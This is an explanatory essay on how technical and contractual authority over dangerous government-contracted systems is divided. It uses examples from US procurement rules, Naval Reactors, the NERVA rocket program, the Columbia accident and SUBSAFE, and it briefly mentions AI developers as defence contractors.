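# Divided technical and contractual authority over dangerous contractor-built systems

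## The powers needed to make a contractor work safely

Governments buy many of their most dangerous systems from private contractors, including reactors, warheads, rockets and, lately, AI models for military use. Often one public body judges whether the engineering is sound while another holds the contract. The first gives technical direction, which means instructing the contractor on how to do engineering work that the contract already covers. The second has contract authority, the power to sign, change, pay under, suspend and terminate the contract. These powers are divided between civilian agencies and military services, between offices of a single agency and, more recently, between an AI developer and the government that buys from it. It is uncertain whether anyone can still make the contractor work safely once the powers are divided.

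Suppose an engineer from a government technical office visits a contractor's plant and finds that the technicians have bypassed an interlock, the switch that cuts power to a test machine when someone opens its door. She tells the plant manager to stop the machine. Whether he has to obey depends on what the contract says and what authority she has in writing, and has little to do with whether she is right about the interlock.

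### From the engineer to the contracting officer and back

Purchases by US executive agencies mostly follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its rewritten opening part, which the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025) reproduces, lets only contracting officers sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. A contracting officer is a procurement official with a written appointment, and usually not an engineer. The officer can name a contracting officer's representative, normally a technical employee, to watch the work. Under the Department of Energy's rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, the representative can monitor, inspect, test, and approve drawings and samples, but cannot do anything that changes the scope, price, terms or conditions of the contract.

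If the engineer holds no such designation, the contractor may treat her order as advice. Suppose she does hold one, and suppose the contract includes the Department of Energy's technical direction clause, *952.242-70 Technical direction*. (It may not. The department's contracting officers can leave the clause out, since *942.270-2 Contract clause* makes it optional.)

The clause gives her power over the engineering. She can shift effort from one task to another, insist on a line of inquiry, fill in details that the statement of work left open, interpret drawings and, where the contract says so, approve or reject technical documents. She must do all of this in writing, and the contractor must then act promptly. But she may not add work beyond the statement of work, or order anything that counts as a change under the contract's changes clause. She also may not raise or lower the cost, the fee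 or the time needed, alter the contract's express terms, or interfere with the contractor's right to perform.

Her order to stop the machine very likely falls under the ban on altering cost or schedule, because stopping takes time and costs money. If the contractor takes that view, the clause forbids it to carry out the order. It must instead write to the contracting officer within five working days and ask for a modification of the contract. The clause does not prevent a sensible plant manager from switching the machine off anyway, but he would do so on his own responsibility. He might also acknowledge the order but neither act on it nor write to the contracting officer, who would then learn of the hazard only if the engineer reported it herself.

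Once the contractor's letter arrives, the contracting officer can reply in three ways. He has thirty days to answer that the direction was within the contract. He has "a reasonable time", which the clause does not define, to announce a change order or tell the contractor to disregard the engineer. The five working days and the thirty days add up to about five weeks. The officer could settle the matter by telephone the same afternoon, but the clause does not require him to.

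The contracting officer also has to decide on the merits. Contracting officers must request and consider the views of specialists in engineering and other fields "as appropriate", in the words of the Department of Energy text, but they do not have to follow this advice.

How the contracting officer can order a working interlock depends on the contract's specification. If the specification calls for one, he can insist on it because the government has already bought it. If the specification doesn't mention one, he needs the changes clause, a standard term that lets him alter the work on his signature alone, as long as the change stays within the contract's scope. The contractor must carry on with the work as changed and receives an equitable adjustment, meaning extra money or time to match.

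Pricing and funding requirements can delay a change order. Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 43, which governs modifications, the contracting officer should agree on a price beforehand if he can, and on many contracts he must first obtain a certificate that funds are available. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the contractor need not spend past the contract's cost limit, so a change order without new money may produce nothing. The same text bars other government staff, including the engineer, from encouraging a contractor to do work that ought to go through a modification.

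The contracting officer needs a stop-work order to halt the machine outright. The standard clause, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, lets him stop all or part of the work by written order at any time, for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. The contractor must comply immediately. This is the power the engineer was looking for, but the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 42, on contract administration, lets the officer omit the clause and requires someone above him to approve each order. It lists advances in the state of the art, engineering breakthroughs and the realignment of programs as typical reasons for an order. Safety is not listed, though a hazard would still qualify because these are only examples. The drafters seem to have had in mind a buyer reconsidering the purchase rather than one who fears for somebody's life.

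If the stop raises the contractor's costs, the contractor can also claim an adjustment from the government, and it recovers its reasonable stopping costs even if the government then terminates the contract for default. The Department of Energy has long used a tougher clause in its contracts for running nuclear sites. Under that clause, the contracting officer can stop work over an imminent danger, and the contractor gets no extra time or fee. The engineer still has to persuade the contracting officer to stop the work.

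A contractor cannot just take a government engineer at her word, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In 1945 farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, told the local agents of a government insurance corporation that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them reseeded on winter wheat acreage. The agents told them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay because a regulation in the Federal Register excluded reseeded wheat. The farmers won in the Idaho courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that its agent is acting within his authority, even if the agent himself did not know his limits.

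The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, since the farmers' belief was reasonable. However reasonable the belief, the government is bound only if its agent had actual authority, conferred by a statute, a regulation or a written delegation. So a contractor that shuts down for two weeks on the engineer's word, and then sends a bill, may find that nobody with the authority to order the shutdown did so. It can ask for ratification, by which an authorised official approves an unauthorised commitment after the fact, but it cannot count on getting it.

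The rule has a good reason behind it, since without it any public employee could commit public money with a verbal promise. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought that it put the burden on the wrong people. He accepted that citizens should turn square corners when they deal with the government but saw no reason why the corners "should constitute a one-way street". He objected that farmers do not read the Federal Register, but this has less force for a defence contractor with a legal department. The safety problem is almost the reverse, because a contractor with better lawyers is less likely to stop work on the word of the person who saw the hazard.

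### The five powers

The example contains five separate powers.

| Power | What it consists of | Who normally holds it in a US contract |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect | Seeing the work, the tests and the records | The contracting officer's representative, or an office that administers the contract |
| To set requirements | Fixing what the product and the work must satisfy | Technical staff draft them; the contracting officer's signature makes them binding |
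| To order a change | Altering the work during the contract | The contracting officer, within the contract's scope |
| To stop work | Halting all or part of the work | The contracting officer, with a superior's approval |
| To penalise | Cutting fee, refusing costs, giving bad ratings, terminating for default | Mostly the contracting officer |

A party can enforce safety if it can find a hazard and make the contractor remove it or stop work, even over the contractor's objection, without needing consent from anyone who is free to refuse. The engineer can give warnings but cannot make the contractor act on them. The contracting officer comes closer, but he relies on others to identify hazards and needs a superior's approval to stop work. The agency that employs them both has all the necessary powers, provided that its departments share information.

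The power to set requirements matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the other powers depend on it. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 42, the offices that administer contracts check compliance with *contractual* safety requirements. If the contract never mentions a hazard, an inspector who sees it can do little more than report it. An engineer can use the same dependence to gain authority, but she has to get the terms she needs into the contract before it is signed. The Department of Energy's clause recognises her right to approve drawings and specifications "where required by the contract", so a contract that requires her approval before a dangerous step gives her something close to a veto.

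Penalties depend largely on how the contractor is paid. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. Carelessness doesn't reduce that fee unless another clause allows it. In an award-fee contract, part of the fee depends on the government's periodic judgement of the work. A fixed-price contractor keeps whatever it saves, including by skipping precautions that nobody wrote down. Fixed-price contracts may soon be more common, because a proposed rule would make them the default and require a justification for anything else, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

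Termination is the heaviest penalty. The government may terminate for default when the contractor has failed to perform, or for its own convenience, in which case it settles the contractor's costs and the contractor carries no blame. Either way the government loses its supplier, so the threat is weak if only one firm can build the machine. A lighter penalty is a bad yearly performance rating, given on a five-step scale, which other agencies consult for three years or more when they choose contractors. The engineer does have a recognised say in this rating, since agencies must generally take input from the technical office, but a yearly rating cannot stop a machine that is already running.

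### New section numbers, and agreements outside the rules

These rules have two sets of numbers because Executive Order 14275 of 2025 set off a rewrite of the entire FAR. The FAR Council, which issues the regulation, posted model texts that year, and nearly every agency adopted them as "class deviations", or authorised departures from the published code. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42*, for instance, put the new Part 42 into use on March 16, 2026. Formal rulemaking has been slower. In June, OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), reported that eight of the twelve rules had been proposed by September 18, with comments open until October 19 and no date for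 final versions.

The rewrite mostly renumbers the provisions on these powers. A comparison by the law firm Crowell shows that the contracting officer's authority has moved from section 1.602 to 1.402, and the power to ratify unauthorised commitments from 1.602-3 to 1.405. The rule on who may modify a contract has moved from 43.102 to 43.202, and the rule on stop-work orders from 42.1303 to 42.1003. The contract clauses keep their numbers: 52.243-1 for changes to fixed-price supply contracts, 52.243-2 for changes to cost-reimbursement contracts, and 52.242-15 for stopping work.

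None of this has to apply to an "other transaction" agreement. Congress allows certain agencies, especially the Department of Defense, to sign these agreements, which are not legally procurement contracts and so fall outside most of the FAR. They are meant to attract firms that will not accept ordinary government contracting, and the department uses them heavily for prototypes. In the summer of 2025 it signed prototype agreements of this kind with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million.

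An other transaction agreement has no changes clause, stop-work clause or technical direction clause unless the parties write one. A careful negotiator could obtain a better safety stop than the standard clause offers, with no 90-day limit and with an engineer's finding as the trigger, but a hurried negotiator could be left with no way to stop work except ending the agreement. The rule in *Merrill* still holds, because the Supreme Court applied it to the government in whatever form it operates. A developer has the same reason as any other contractor to ask exactly who is giving an order.

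### Three divisions, and why US law made one of them

The engineer and the contracting officer in the example work for the same agency. They may report to different bosses, but one person above them both can settle the dispute.

When the engineers belong to one agency and the contract to another, no such person exists below the President. Each agency has its own budget and priorities. The rewritten Part 1 does allow agency heads to agree that one agency will delegate contracting functions to the other, or that the two will set up a joint office, which both staff and which acts for both. Part 42 also directs agencies to use agreements to prevent duplicate inspections of the same contractor. This saves money and spares the contractor some visits, but it can also mean that an agency with a safety concern has to rely on another agency's inspectors for its information about the plant.

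Authority is divided differently between an AI developer and a government, because the contractor itself has the deepest technical knowledge. The developer may try to bind its customer through a usage restriction, a contract term that prohibits the customer from using its model in certain ways. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was over such terms. The five powers still work as a test here, but for each one we also have to ask which party holds it over the other. For example, a developer that can switch off its service has a power to stop work that it can use against the government.

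Congress deliberately chose to divide the work between two agencies. The US Army ran the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the work to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because Congress wanted civilians to control such a destructive technology. The AEC lasted until 1975, and its work on reactors and weapons later passed to the Department of Energy. The AEC owned the nuclear material and the plants that made it, and it placed the contracts. The armed services would carry the weapons and run the military reactors, so they set the requirements for power, size and schedule. The Act gave them a Military Liaison Committee that could object to AEC actions. Objections went through the service secretaries to the President, whose decision was final.

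The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private industry, kept this allocation for military work. Section 91a has the AEC carry out military research and, with the President's consent, make weapons. Section 91b lets the President make exceptions by directing the AEC to hand over nuclear material or weapons to the Department of Defense, or to authorise the department to make or acquire its own atomic weapons and "utilization facilities", a term that covers reactors. The civilian contract was therefore the normal route for military reactors, but the law did not require it for every one. Another section of the Act exempts reactors acquired under this exception from licensing, which removes the outside regulator along with the civilian contract.

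On the normal route, a service that objected to something in an AEC contractor's reactor was in roughly the same position as the engineer with her interlock. It could inspect and complain, but it had to ask the AEC, which held the contract, to act. The AEC, in turn, had to satisfy a customer that wanted the reactor soon and could appeal to the President. The Army trained its reactor crews under this arrangement on SL-1, the small AEC-owned reactor in Idaho that exploded in January 1961, killing three men.

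### Four views of how to arrange the powers

Some would give authority over both engineering decisions and the contract to a single office, or to a dual-hatted official who holds posts in two agencies with the powers of each, so that whoever sees a hazard can act on it. Others would leave the contract with the program office, which is responsible for delivering the system on time and within budget, but give a separate technical authority control over the technical requirements and every exception to them. Advocates of dual control want dangerous steps to require the consent of two agencies, so that neither can take a risk alone. Still others would rely on a regulator whose orders bind the contractor by law, regardless of who is paying.

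These views rest on different guesses about what happens after someone gives a warning. Those who favour the single office expect warnings from an engineer who doesn't control the contract to be heard politely but not acted on. Those who favour a separate technical authority expect an office with a deadline to stop listening to its own engineers. People also disagree about whether a contractor with two government customers benefits by playing one against the other or only suffers from two sets of instructions. Each view gives the power to stop work to someone different: the head of the single office, a technical authority that withholds its approval, either of two agencies that refuses consent, or a regulator with no delivery date to meet.

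## The case for one office that holds both powers

The engineer who found the bypassed interlock could not stop the machine because someone else held the contract. The simplest remedy is to put the engineers and the contract under the same boss. The US Navy has run its nuclear propulsion program roughly this way since 1949, through an office called Naval Reactors that belongs to two departments. Naval Reactors directs the contractors that design, build and service the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and oversees crew training.

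Hyman Rickover, the naval engineer who created the office and ran it until 1982, defended it in terms of responsibility. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he often said, according to the American Nuclear Society article *Access anywhere, anytime*. Dividing authority makes it easy for people to act as if their own responsibility had shrunk. An engineer who has warned the contracting officer may feel that she has done her part, while he may feel that interlocks were never his job. If both work for one official who answers for the engineering, the money and the crew, neither can pass the problem to another agency and forget it.

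Rickover's staff also thought that a government office could not supervise work it did not understand. Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, writes in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the office wanted engineers as capable as the contractors' best people. Otherwise it would depend on the contractors' own proposals, and could neither spot their weaknesses nor force them to improve. He calls this approach "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" practised elsewhere in the Department of Energy (DOE). His use of the phrase is broader than that in the standard contract clause, because the customer sets the standards and approves the detailed specifications.

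Selecting and training such people took effort. Krahn describes three mostly technical interviews with senior staff, followed by one with Rickover. Recruits then took an introductory course at headquarters and a graduate course in reactor engineering at a program laboratory. They also spent three weeks on shift at a working reactor and two weeks at a shipyard.

Rickover's staff called themselves a "demanding customer". They used their expertise mainly to make the contractor manage its own work properly, and did not try to do that work themselves. Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959* compares a laboratory to a violinist and headquarters to a conductor who chooses the music but does not explain how to hold the bow.

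Another argument for combining the powers is cost. A technical office with no budget can ask for anything, so the people who hold the budget learn to discount its requests. An office with both powers has to pay for the precautions it demands, and the contractor knows it can pay. Rickover would have a finished installation ripped out and replaced on the mere suspicion of a fault, according to the foreword of Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a history prepared for DOE.

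### One director with two posts

Rickover already ran the nuclear power office in the Navy's Bureau of Ships when the AEC put him in charge of its own Naval Reactors Branch in 1949. Bovey recounts that almost 90 per cent of the program's research and development money came through the AEC, when the program was spending around $100 million a year on such work. Holding both posts let Rickover instruct the AEC's contractors himself, whereas with only his Navy post he would have had to ask the AEC to do it.

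He also had a single staff at headquarters, about 90 scientists and engineers by 1957, who worked interchangeably for the two agencies. They dealt directly with the laboratories on technical questions, while a program field office at each site handled budgets and contracting.

When Rickover retired, President Reagan put the arrangement into Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The order describes one program with a unit in DOE and another in the Navy, and requires the same person to head both. In DOE, the director supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and is responsible for the design, acquisition, construction, inspection, testing and disposal of naval reactors. The director has most of the same responsibilities in the Navy. In both departments, the director writes and enforces the safety standards and has a say in choosing and training the people who run the reactors.

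The President must approve the director's appointment, which lasts eight years. The single office still depends on a small amount of dual control, because ending the appointment early requires the agreement of both the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy. Neither secretary alone can dismiss a director for delaying a ship at an inconvenient time.

Congress has since provided that the order stays in force until changed by law, so later Presidents cannot change it on their own. The current provision, section 6102 of title 10, dates from December 2025 and replaced a similar one elsewhere in the US Code, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*. Under section 2406 of title 50, published by govinfo, the government's online library, the director is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that looks after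 nuclear weapons. The director reports to the Secretary of Energy through the head of the NNSA, whose authority does not extend to the naval reactor functions in the order, according to govinfo's *Administrator for Nuclear Security*.

A neighbouring section protects NNSA contractors from conflicting orders. Their employees do not answer to any DOE official outside the NNSA except the Secretary, so a safety inspector from another part of DOE cannot overrule Naval Reactors' instructions to an engineer at Bettis.

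The order gives the director responsibility for procurement but does not make him a contracting officer, so a contracting officer still has to sign the contracts. Naval Reactors has two contracts with the company that runs its laboratories, one for each department. When Naval Reactors chose Fluor Marine Propulsion to replace Bechtel, the naval magazine Seapower reported that the two together were worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government exercised every option. The laboratory staff formally have two government customers, but the same headquarters makes the engineering decisions for both.

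### A faulty batch of valves

Suppose a Naval Reactors representative at the Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, discovers that a batch of valves passed inspection only because the test gauge was wrong. Six of the valves are in a test rig there. Another forty are at a private shipyard, where workers are fitting them to a submarine's reactor plant.

The representative stops the rig and reports to headquarters, because field staff answer to headquarters, not to the laboratory's managers. The engineers responsible for the valve requirement decide that the whole batch must be removed.

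At the laboratory, the director's authority to give this order comes from the director's DOE post. If the contract already calls for valves that meet the specification, the order is technical direction and nobody has to sign anything new. If headquarters decides the specification was too weak and wants a better valve, a contracting officer may have to change the DOE contract. DOE pays, unless the contract or the supplier's warranty puts the cost on someone else. The money comes from the Naval Reactors account, which is listed separately in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

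At the shipyard, the director gives the same order from his Navy post. If the yard has installed valves that do not meet its contract, whether the yard or the Navy pays depends on the contract's terms. If headquarters has raised the standard, the Navy normally has to pay for the change. Here the director may need a signature from outside his staff, because a shipbuilding contract covers the entire submarine and another part of the Navy usually manages it. He also cannot use DOE's budget to pay for the submarine's valves, even if DOE has money to spare.

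The dual-hatted arrangement therefore still has two budgets and two sets of contract files. Its advantage is that one group of engineers, who know about all forty-six valves, decides once what to do with them. With separate agencies, DOE's engineers would have written to the Navy, and the Navy's engineers might have reopened the question while the yard kept welding.

Naval Reactors comes close to holding all five powers. It inspects through field offices at every laboratory site. It also sets its own requirements, and a contractor generally needs written approval from headquarters to depart from one. According to *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), this authority extends to ordinary workplace safety at the laboratories, where Naval Reactors makes and enforces rules independently of the rest of DOE. Subcontractors have to accept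 equivalent rules in their contracts, so an inspector who sees a hazard can usually point to a term that forbids it.

The greatest difference from ordinary contracting is the power to stop work. Ordinarily, even the contracting officer needs a superior's approval to do so. At Naval Reactors, by the office's own account from the early 2000s, a site representative could stop a job without asking. If the representative shut down a training reactor, it could not restart until the director agreed. This puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to continue. Representatives rarely had to use the power, because the sites knew what government intervention would mean and usually stopped first.

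The office can impose penalties beyond cutting a fee. Bovey notes that from the early 1950s it assessed the laboratories' own employees and demanded the replacement of those it judged inadequate. Companies also feared Rickover because he controlled so much contract money, according to the retired submariner who wrote the foreword to Duncan's history. They were therefore unlikely to treat his orders as mere advice.

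### The record, and who compiled it

ANS reports that American nuclear-powered ships have safely steamed more than 179 million miles since 1948, which is the most familiar figure for the program's safety. The count starts when the program began, although the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, did not go to sea until 1955. The Navy must be the original source, because only the Navy has the ships' logs. But miles measure how much the reactors have been used, so the claim about safety depends entirely on the word "safely".

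Reactor-years, the number of reactors multiplied by the years they have run, would be more useful for estimating risk. The office was responsible for about a hundred operating reactors in the early 2000s. If that was the average over forty years, which is only a rough guess, the total would be 4,000 reactor-years. The program claims that it has never had a reactor accident. Even if the true rate of serious accidents were one in 1,300 reactor-years, or one every thirteen years on average in a fleet of a hundred, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no accidents in 4,000 reactor-years. A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent accidents, but it cannot show that the risk is negligible.

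For 2025, Mueller and colleagues report 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. The rate for US general industry in 2024 was 2.6. They also report no work-related deaths at the program's DOE facilities in forty years.

These numbers are impressive, though the comparison somewhat favours the office. Many of the 8,000 or so people at its laboratory sites are scientists and engineers, who spend less time around heavy machinery than the average industrial worker. The figures also leave out the shipyards, where other Navy organisations are responsible for ordinary workplace safety. They don't cover dangers in the rest of a submarine either, for which the Navy created SUBSAFE, a separate safety program, after *Thresher* sank in 1963.

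Three program employees wrote the injury report, and the program's director approved it. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), the program's account of its radioactive waste, was also written by program employees and approved by the director. A reader can want an outside opinion on both reports without suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

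### How much credit the structure deserves

A good record under a single office does not prove that the single office produced it. The most obvious difficulty is that Naval Reactors largely regulates itself. It must deliver the reactors the fleet needs and also decide whether they are safe enough, and no outside regulator licenses them.

Admiral Houston, the current director, told a Senate committee in 2025 that the program protects people through close regulatory oversight of all its own work and documents this in public annual reports. In 2026 he again credited this oversight with strengthening trust in the program. Houston addressed whether the office checks its contractors, but not who checks the office.

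A better defence rests on the office's incentives. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, Rickover knew that even a small accident would give his enemies in the Navy an excuse to remove him and would set the whole project back. An office that will take all the blame for an accident has a strong reason to look for hazards, but also to keep quiet about the ones it finds. Mueller and colleagues report that near-miss incidents have generally declined for nearly twenty years and take this as a sign that the program's vigilance works. They may well be right, but the count could also be falling because people report fewer near misses, and only an outsider with access to the sites could tell the difference.

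Outsiders do review parts of the program. A Senate report required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the program's plans for contaminated sites, which it did in *Environmental Liabilities* (2026). According to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026), the office put its cleanup liabilities at $6.5 billion and could save billions by working with DOE's cleanup office. This scrutiny of waste and money is useful, but it does not replace an independent judgement on a reactor design.

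Secrecy makes such a judgement harder to get. The design of naval fuel is classified, according to a federal notice republished on the website FedOps. The public annual reports that Houston mentions cover injuries and waste, and a reader can compare them from year to year, but an independent engineer cannot use them to work out how much margin a reactor core has.

The office's example may not apply everywhere. Bettis and Knolls work only on naval propulsion, and the office settled early on one basic technology, the reactor cooled by pressurised water. It tried liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, which went to sea in 1957, but the sodium caused repeated maintenance problems, and the Navy converted the submarine to pressurised water in 1959. An agency with dozens of unrelated products cannot concentrate its experience in this way. Krahn thinks that people overstate such differences and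 that other parts of DOE could adopt the office's methods. He is probably right about training and selection, which do not depend on what an organisation makes. It is less clear that one director could master the engineering of everything DOE buys.

Rickover also had the money to rip out suspect work because Congress kept paying for it. A poorer program might have left the work in place whoever was in charge. Defenders of the single office can fairly reply that this supports their case, since an engineer with no budget cannot rip out anything. But that shows only that the office needs control of the money, not that it will spend the money on safety when funds are short.

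Rickover's personal influence is the hardest part of the explanation to separate from the rest. He ran the program for thirty-six years, from its beginnings in 1946, and according to the foreword his real power came from Congress. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate refused to approve the Navy's list of new admirals until the Secretary of the Navy convened a special board, which promoted him. Under a leader with less protection from Congress, the same organisation might not have lasted until *Nautilus* was finished.

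The best reply is that the program has run for more than four decades without Rickover. The forty years without a work-related death at its DOE sites all came after he retired. His successors have held the same two posts, and Executive Order 12344 gives them some of the job security that he had to get from his friends in the Senate. This is decent evidence that the system did not depend on one man.

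It is weaker evidence for combining the two posts, because his successors also inherited his standards, training schools and staff. Krahn suggests that how the office chose and trained people may have contributed more to its success than its better-known management principles. If so, another agency could give one director both posts and gain very little.

Sources disagree even about which personnel practices mattered. Krahn considers the candidate interviews crucial, but the submariner who wrote the foreword thought Rickover's own interviews were displays of dominance that seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and that the candidates he rejected were as good as those he accepted.

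The two posts do seem to have given these experts authority they could use over the contractor. Without it, they would have been in the same position as the engineer with the interlock, only better trained. The record of Naval Reactors therefore supports the limited claim that an office with both powers can enforce safety when its people are competent and want to. An outside check is supposed to show whether they still want to under a weak director or a shrinking budget.

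### The office that built a nuclear rocket

The AEC also shared the Space Nuclear Propulsion Office with the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). The office managed the development of NERVA, a rocket engine in which a reactor heated liquid hydrogen and drove it out through a nozzle. The engine was expected to produce nearly twice as much thrust as the best chemical engines from the same flow of propellant. NASA wanted the engine and the AEC had the reactor technology, so neither could develop it alone.

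Unlike Naval Reactors, the joint office put the engine under a single prime contract. *NERVA* (Ledbetter, Eaton and Habas, 1969) describes how the Aerojet-General Corporation took responsibility for the whole engine, with Westinghouse as its main subcontractor for the nuclear part. The office could hold one company accountable if the reactor and the pumps did not work together, and Aerojet had one government customer to satisfy. The GAO has recommended single contracts for agencies that share a contractor, for much the same reason.

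The program had a serious setback in November 1962, when the AEC's Los Alamos laboratory tested a reactor called Kiwi B4A and it failed, drawing attention to a vibration problem in the core. Engineers tested components and ran fluid through the core without nuclear power until they found the cause, and then changed the design. Later reactors from both Los Alamos and the NERVA contractors ran successfully, and by 1969 the program had tested eleven in a row without a failure. The joint office had evidently got a lesson from a government laboratory into a company's design, which agencies with separate programs often find difficult.

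This is good evidence about management, though all three authors worked for Aerojet and had no reason to dwell on quarrels with their customer. It provides very little evidence about safety in use. By 1969 the reactors had run at power for a little over nine hours in total, all on ground test stands, and only about half of that was at or near their design power. The government cancelled the program in 1973, before any NERVA engine had flown.

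A submarine reactor runs for more than nine hours on its first day at sea. It then has to run for years as crews change and parts wear out, while admirals ask when the ship can sail again. By contrast, nobody ever had to decide whether to keep a working NERVA engine on the ground because of a suspect weld.

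## The case for a safety authority outside the program office

Before every space shuttle flight, NASA's managers had to decide whether a suspect part should keep the shuttle on the ground. The office that made most of these decisions was also responsible for the launch schedule and the budget. Supporters of a separate safety authority think such an office will eventually sacrifice safety to save time, however good its engineers are. Their main evidence is the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

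The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The Shuttle Program office controlled the schedule, cost, technical requirements and waivers (formal permissions to depart from a requirement).

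A program manager who can waive safety requirements feels the effects of a delay at once. A waiver slightly raises the chance of disaster, but most flights still end safely. Each safe landing makes the waiver look more reasonable, so the next one is easier to grant.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. NASA launched the next shuttle without explaining why the foam had come off. After foam hit *Columbia*, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind the earlier launch and called it "lousy" in an email. The board partly blamed pressure to keep to the schedule for building the International Space Station.

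The engineers assessing the damage to *Columbia* asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it, whereas a sound safety system would have required the managers to prove that it was safe.

NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It gave a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, and no spacecraft can carry a spare for everything, so the total alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But the board found that more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

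NASA already had safety staff who could have objected, but they were largely silent. The board thought one reason was how NASA paid them. The program "bought" safety services from NASA's field centers, so the safety staff depended on the office they were supposed to check for their pay. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the center, the program and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

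NASA had received the same criticism before. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told it to set up an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority, and the programs still funded the safety staff. Congress's auditors complained about the funding in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

### A separate owner for the requirements

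The board recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International.

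The power to decide what counts as an anomaly might have mattered most with the foam, because once a program classifies a problem as maintenance, nobody needs a waiver for it.

The board's models included the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company whose engineers send the US Air Force a letter before a launch to confirm that the rocket is ready. The Air Force's rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. These figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum. The Air Force may also have flown more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the letters.

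The board also cited Naval Reactors as support, because the office keeps technical authority separate from program management in safety matters. Both sides can cite the office, because it holds technical and contractual authority over the reactor but is outside the program that builds the rest of the submarine.

The closest model was SUBSAFE, the Navy's program for preventing submarines from flooding. The submarine *Thresher* sank off New England on April 10, 1963, during a deep dive after a stay in the shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room.

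In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, the Navy's head of ship design and engineering, described the shipyard's inspections of *Thresher* to a House committee. The ship had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The yard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, and 14 per cent fell below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard. The yard had done the tests on condition that they did not delay the ship.

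The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after the sinking. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Three parties share the decisions. A program manager controls the money and the schedule. A technical authority, made up of engineers, owns the requirements. A safety assurance office checks that the submarine and its records meet them. According to the board, a program manager could not adjust a requirement without approval from both of the others.

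### A request for an exception

Suppose that three weeks before a new submarine's sea trials, a private shipyard discovers it has no record of the pressure test on one seawater joint. The joint now sits behind finished equipment, and reaching it would take a month. The yard's managers are fairly sure somebody did the test. They ask the Navy to accept the joint as it is.

The program manager can refuse the yard's request immediately, because the contract calls for a tested joint. If he would rather keep the trial date, he can support the request but cannot grant it.

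The technical authority's engineers work out how much load the joint carries and what would happen if it failed. They may refuse, or agree with a condition, such as keeping the submarine in shallow water until the yard can reach the joint. They do not have to weigh the risk against a month's delay, because they are not responsible for the date.

The safety assurance office then reviews the evidence. SUBSAFE requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record or measurement that somebody else can verify. If the yard has offered the test record of a similar joint, and the office finds that the two joints came from different batches, it can refuse the exception even though the engineers were ready to allow it.

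The program manager can now have the equipment removed and the joint tested, or he can appeal to a superior. If he wins an exception, the contracting officer may still have to change the contract to match. The program manager can't privately agree with the yard that the joint is probably fine.

The technical authority sets the requirements, and the assurance office inspects. The program manager and the contracting officer keep the power to order changes and penalise the yard. Both safety offices can keep the finished submarine from diving deep, so neither needs to stop work at the yard. After the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy limited the depth and manoeuvres of its existing submarines until each had passed certification.

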